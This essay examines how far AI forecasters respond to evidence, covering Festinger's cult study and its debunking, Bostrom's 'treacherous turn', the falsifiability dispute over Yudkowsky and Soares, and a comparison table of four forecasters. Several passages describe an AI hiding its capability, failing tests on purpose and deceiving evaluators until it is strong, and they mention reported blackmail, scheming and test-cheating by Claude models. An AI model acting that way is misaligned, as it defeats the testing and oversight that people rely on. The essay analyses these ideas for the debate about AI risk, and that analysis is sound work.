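Moving a forecast date when progress is slow is a response to evidence. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, a critic's essay, therefore contradicts itself when it complains that no evidence affects the *AI 2027* authors' predictions and also that they "just move the timeline". The critic would have a point if the dates only ever moved later and nobody counted the old ones as misses. But Lifland and his colleagues have moved their dates earlier as well as later.

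A forecaster can also revise too much. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the squared changes in a well-calibrated person's probability should add up, on average, to 0.25 by the time the answer is known. Someone who goes from 50% to 90% and back has already used up

0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

This can happen once to anybody, but a person who does it on question after question is overreacting to the news.

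A forecaster's hopes are harder to observe than the dates she predicts, but one useful sign of their influence is whether she ever predicts something she would hate or doubts something she would love. A closed group may listen politely to critics and still treat their disagreement as evidence that something is wrong with them, so we should also check whether criticism has ever changed a forecast.

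### After a prophecy fails

Passing one of these tests is not enough. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, made a prediction that anyone could check. She announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. She believed that beings from space were sending her messages.

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined Martin's group, posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when no saucers or flood came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. Members who had avoided publicity then began to seek converts. The psychologists argued that they did this to ease cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they know conflicts with what they believe. People who compare AI forecasters with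 cults often rely on this story, since it suggests that a failed prediction makes believers more fervent.

Festinger's account may be false. Thomas Kelly, an independent researcher and not the philosopher who wrote *Bias*, examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), he argues that the group sought converts long before the flood was due and gave up the prophecy soon afterwards. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had published her warnings in a UFO magazine and announced a book of her teachings. The group dissolved after the prophecy failed. Martin went on teaching for decades, but none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy or the message that explained its failure.

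The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers believed that Riecken had a special spiritual status and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then returned and announced that his doubts had gone. She wrote the message about the light only after that. He admitted in his notes that he had "precipitated" the scene in the house.

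Other researchers have mostly not found the same pattern. Hardyck and Braden (1962) studied Pentecostals whose predicted disaster did not happen, and saw no burst of recruitment. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions harmed recruitment. The religion scholars Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson still concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find than ones that dissolved. He says that of Melton's five examples of survival, two groups fell apart at once, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

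Kelly's case is weaker on what the members privately believed. He says that Martin recanted, citing her 1955 statement to a magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. These remarks sound more like the Jehovah's Witnesses' claim that Christ had returned invisibly than an admission of error. Both also continued to believe in messages from space. The evidence suggests that people can drop a prediction tied to a date, and lose interest in defending it, while keeping the outlook behind it.

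A critic therefore can't assume that a missed date will make AI forecasters more fervent. Forecasters can reasonably keep their general outlook after a miss if they had good evidence for it that didn't depend on the date. A post with the same title as Kelly's paper, *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, notes that Yudkowsky relied on the 1956 book in an essay about group beliefs, so Kelly's findings are awkward for believers as well as critics.

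### An AI that behaves well until it is strong

The tests are hardest to apply to claims about deliberate concealment. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a dangerous AI might behave well for as long as people could stop it and turn against them once they couldn't. If developers planned to test an AI in a sealed environment and release it only if it seemed harmless, a dangerous AI that understood the plan would try to seem harmless. It might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it was.

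In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compares this argument with a position in the philosophy of religion. Many philosophers think that evil is evidence against God's existence, because a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. William Rowe imagined a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that since the suffering seems to serve no greater good, it probably serves none, and God probably doesn't exist.

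Sceptical theists reject the inference that an evil probably serves no purpose because it seems to serve none. They say that humans know only some of the goods that exist and have no reason to think these are representative, so God might have a reason for the evil that we could never grasp. According to Danaher, Bostrom reasons in the same way about hidden danger rather than hidden good when he refuses to infer that an apparently harmless AI is harmless. Both arguments rely on the possibility that a much greater mind may have plans we can't see.

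Sceptical theism may prove too much. If you found a child in the woods, tied to a tree and bleeding, you should obviously help. But if any suffering might serve a good beyond your understanding, you can't tell whether helping would do more harm than leaving the child there. Critics conclude that sceptical theism leads to moral paralysis and should be given up, though its defenders deny that it has this consequence.

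Danaher sees a similar cost in the treacherous turn. If an AI could hide its intelligence, one might be doing so already. In 2015 his candidates were Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system. He draws two opposite conclusions from this and does not choose between them:

- The idea is absurd and needs revising. We successfully rely on the past behaviour of machines all the time, and refusing to do so resembles refusing to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow. Careful testing should reassure us.
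- The idea is right, and Bostrom isn't worried enough. We have no idea what a superintelligence would think of, so we should shut down all AI research and hope that none of our creations has already turned.

He mentions one point in favour of the alarming conclusion. If God made everything, everything we see is some evidence of God's intentions, but we would know an AI mainly from artificial tests.

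The paradox is sharpest if good behaviour is no evidence of safety at all, and that depends on how well the AI can deceive. Suppose a developer thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe system would pass the tests 95% of the time. A dangerous one would pass 70% of the time, because it sometimes gives itself away. If the system passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls to

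0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 42%,

and if it fails, the probability rises to

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%.

A perfect deceiver would pass as often as a safe system, so a pass would leave the probability at 50%. Danaher's reassuring conclusion therefore suits systems like Watson, which nobody had reason to think could deceive its makers. The alarming one suits systems far more capable than the people testing them, so neither conclusion fits every AI.

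Someone who fears a treacherous turn can also say in advance what observation would weaken that fear. Unless AI systems go from never deceiving anyone to deceiving perfectly in a single step, some should make clumsy attempts and get caught. Bostrom allowed for such a stage but thought it might be very short. If researchers searched hard through many generations of increasingly capable systems and caught none attempting deception, that person should be less afraid.

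A determined believer could still say that the AI had skipped the clumsy stage. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) describes the same difficulty for a detective, who knows that the culprit may have planted evidence to frame someone else. The detective can reasonably keep suspecting someone for a while, and there is no exact point at which the suspicion becomes paranoid. But before she starts looking for evidence, a forecaster can choose the point at which she will give up her hypothesis.

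### Are stories of doom unfalsifiable?

Critics say that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, have chosen no such point. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will acquire goals very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than humanity, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

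In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call this method closer to theology than to science. They co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work with AI, and they begin by noting that their critics think this will destroy the world. They therefore have a strong motive to find the book unconvincing, but readers can check their argument without trusting them.

Barnett and colleagues object that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence and none about earlier systems. They don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce a hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained these systems repeatedly until they sounded friendly, so sounding friendly reveals little about their goals. Barnett and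 colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence.

The comparison leaves out why we trust the colleague. People have shared food countless times and hardly ever poisoned it, but we have no record of how superintelligent systems behave. The colleague also didn't learn to bring cookies by being trained until he got it right.

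Yudkowsky and Soares still can't completely disregard friendly behaviour as evidence. In an online appendix, they list harmful behaviour that they say supports their theory, including blackmail and scheming by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If such behaviour makes alien goals more probable, each friendly conversation must make them less probable, though perhaps only very slightly.

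Barnett and colleagues say the behaviour on the list counts against the theory because it is human, not alien. This reply is as flexible as the theory they are attacking, because people have done so many things that it is hard to think of a harmful act that would not count as human. Each side should say beforehand which behaviour it would consider alien. Whether the behaviour is human or alien may matter less than either side assumes, because, as one commenter on the essay points out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be disastrous too.

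Yudkowsky answers the charge of unfalsifiability by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. The example shows that a forecast can be sound without including the intermediate steps. But the beginner's confidence rests on a long record of grandmasters beating beginners, and the example doesn't show that human extinction is predictable in the same way.

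Some defenders add that whether a forecast is testable depends on which rival forecast it is compared with. In one example, three observers see a dog in a burning room. The first says the fire will spread and kill the dog, the second says it will go out, and the third says it will spread but spare the dog. When the fire spreads, the second observer is proved wrong, but there is not yet any evidence to decide between the first and third. On this view, people who predicted AI doom did make testable predictions, namely that AGI would arrive within our lifetimes and would be a unified agent that pursues goals, not a set of separate tools. But those predictions don't distinguish them from someone who expects the same AI to be harmless.

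The objection that pessimistic forecasts can't be tested is fair, and it applies to optimistic ones too. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. No one has tried this on a system strong enough to defeat its developers. But neither side can justify confidence in its own forecast by pointing out that the other's is equally untestable.

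Yudkowsky has made at least one intermediate prediction that differed from that of a less pessimistic expert, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In a public exchange, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave less than 8%. AI did reach that level, so the result favoured Yudkowsky by at least two to one. But like the 2022 tournament's AI results, this was evidence only about the speed of progress.

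Evidence about the path to superhuman AI could still bear on how dangerous it would be. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will have only one chance, because every method must be in place before an AI can kill everyone, and must then work the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over. They compare such an AI to Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to switch off but can't conquer the world. A sudden jump in power would favour Yudkowsky and Soares, and a long middle period with successful repairs would favour their critics, though neither would be conclusive. Slow progress might not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, because they compare AI to dragons that will roast their owners when fully grown, however slowly they grow. Lawfare's review of their book lists what happens before the first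 superhuman AI among three questions that they leave open.

A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but high confidence in it should worry a reader. The book's title states its claim with almost no doubt.

### Four cases

The tests apply to people with very different expectations. *AI 2027* warns of catastrophe, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, while Kurzweil expects something close to paradise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that current methods will produce real intelligence.

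Forecasters shouldn't be the only ones to score their own predictions. Kurzweil, who has one of the longest records of any forecaster, made many predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). When he reviewed 147 of them in 2010, he counted 127 (86%) as entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong later divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them. They judged only a little over 40% to be true or weakly true. One clear miss was the prediction that people would create most text by dictating to a computer.

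Since 1999 Kurzweil has expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that one would. Since 2005 he has expected the Singularity in 2045. Keeping a date is reasonable if the evidence keeps supporting it, and 2029 no longer looks early beside other forecasts. But he kept that date through both fast and slow periods of progress, so it is hard to tell what evidence would have changed his mind. He also openly hopes to live a very long time and expects technology to make that possible.

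Marcus's criteria for intelligence are easy to trace. In 2014 he proposed that a program should be able to watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. In 2022 he listed five things he thought AI would not be able to do by 2029, including understanding a film, understanding a novel and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. At the end of 2024 he agreed on ten tasks for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, on what AI could do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage kept the film and novel tasks, dropped the cooking task, and added Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

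The new tasks are harder, since most people can understand a film but hardly anyone wins a Nobel Prize. That looks like moving the target, although the bet concerned a more ambitious claim about AI, and Brundage accepted the terms. Marcus is more open to this criticism for his smaller examples. In 2020 he published simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, such as what you start by dropping matches on logs in a fireplace. GPT-3 answered many of them correctly. Marcus and a colleague then published new mistakes and concluded that GPT-3 still had no idea what it was talking about. They may have been right, but anyone who counts failures as evidence that a system lacks understanding must also count successes as some evidence that it understands.

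| Test | *AI 2027* authors | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated claims | Pass: dates, definitions and probabilities | Mostly pass: dates, but few probabilities | Mostly fail: the book's main claim has no date | Pass: tasks for 2027 and 2029 |
| Observations named in advance | Pass: their model gave odds on the speed-up that later surprised them | Partly: the Turing test bet | Mostly fail: few signs short of superintelligence | Pass for the lists, fail for the smaller examples |
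| Revision in both directions | Pass: later in 2025, earlier in 2026 | Fail: the main dates have not moved | Partly: Yudkowsky once reversed his view, towards alarm | Partly: the tasks change, but the diagnosis doesn't |
| Scoring of past errors | Pass: they checked their predictions for 2025 | Partly: he scores himself far higher than others do | Partly: Yudkowsky disowned an early forecast, but keeps no regular score | Partly: he reviews his own yearly predictions |
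| Facts apart from hopes | Mostly pass: they admit possible bias | Fail: he predicts the long life he wants | Partly: the book is also a campaign, but for a future they don't want to see confirmed | Partly: failure of current methods would favour the approach he recommends |
| Tolerance of dissent | Pass: they accepted a serious criticism of their model | Pass: he answers critics at length | Mostly pass: they publish replies to objections | Pass: he agreed terms with an opponent |

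We shouldn't score forecasts by adding up the tests they pass, because the tests overlap and some forecasts are easier to check than others. *AI 2027* does best, but it passes almost entirely on its predictions of when AI will reach certain abilities. One of its endings, in which AI deceives people and then kills them, is no easier to test than Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares do worst at giving dates and at saying in advance what they expect to observe, partly because they make a conditional claim about something nobody has built. They could still improve by saying what they expect to see in the next few generations of AI if they are right, and what they expect if Barnett and colleagues are.

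### What a pass is worth

A forecaster can pass every test and still be wrong, as Turing was. His prediction for 2000 was easy to score, and he answered his critics' objections. Someone who fails the tests can also be right. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and constantly predicting doom, and still be right.

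The tests measure how fast a forecaster would correct an error, and that depends on how much evidence arrives. Suppose two people each give a 50% probability to a claim that is false. Once a year they see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. After three years, the one who responds to evidence has odds of

1 × (1/3)³ = 1 to 27,

or a probability of about 4%. The one with a closed belief is still at 50%. Benchmark forecasts are like this, so a forecaster's openness should soon make her more accurate about them. But suppose the claim is that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and that the evidence available beforehand is only 1.1 times as likely if it is false. After three years, the open-minded person has moved from 50% to just 43%.
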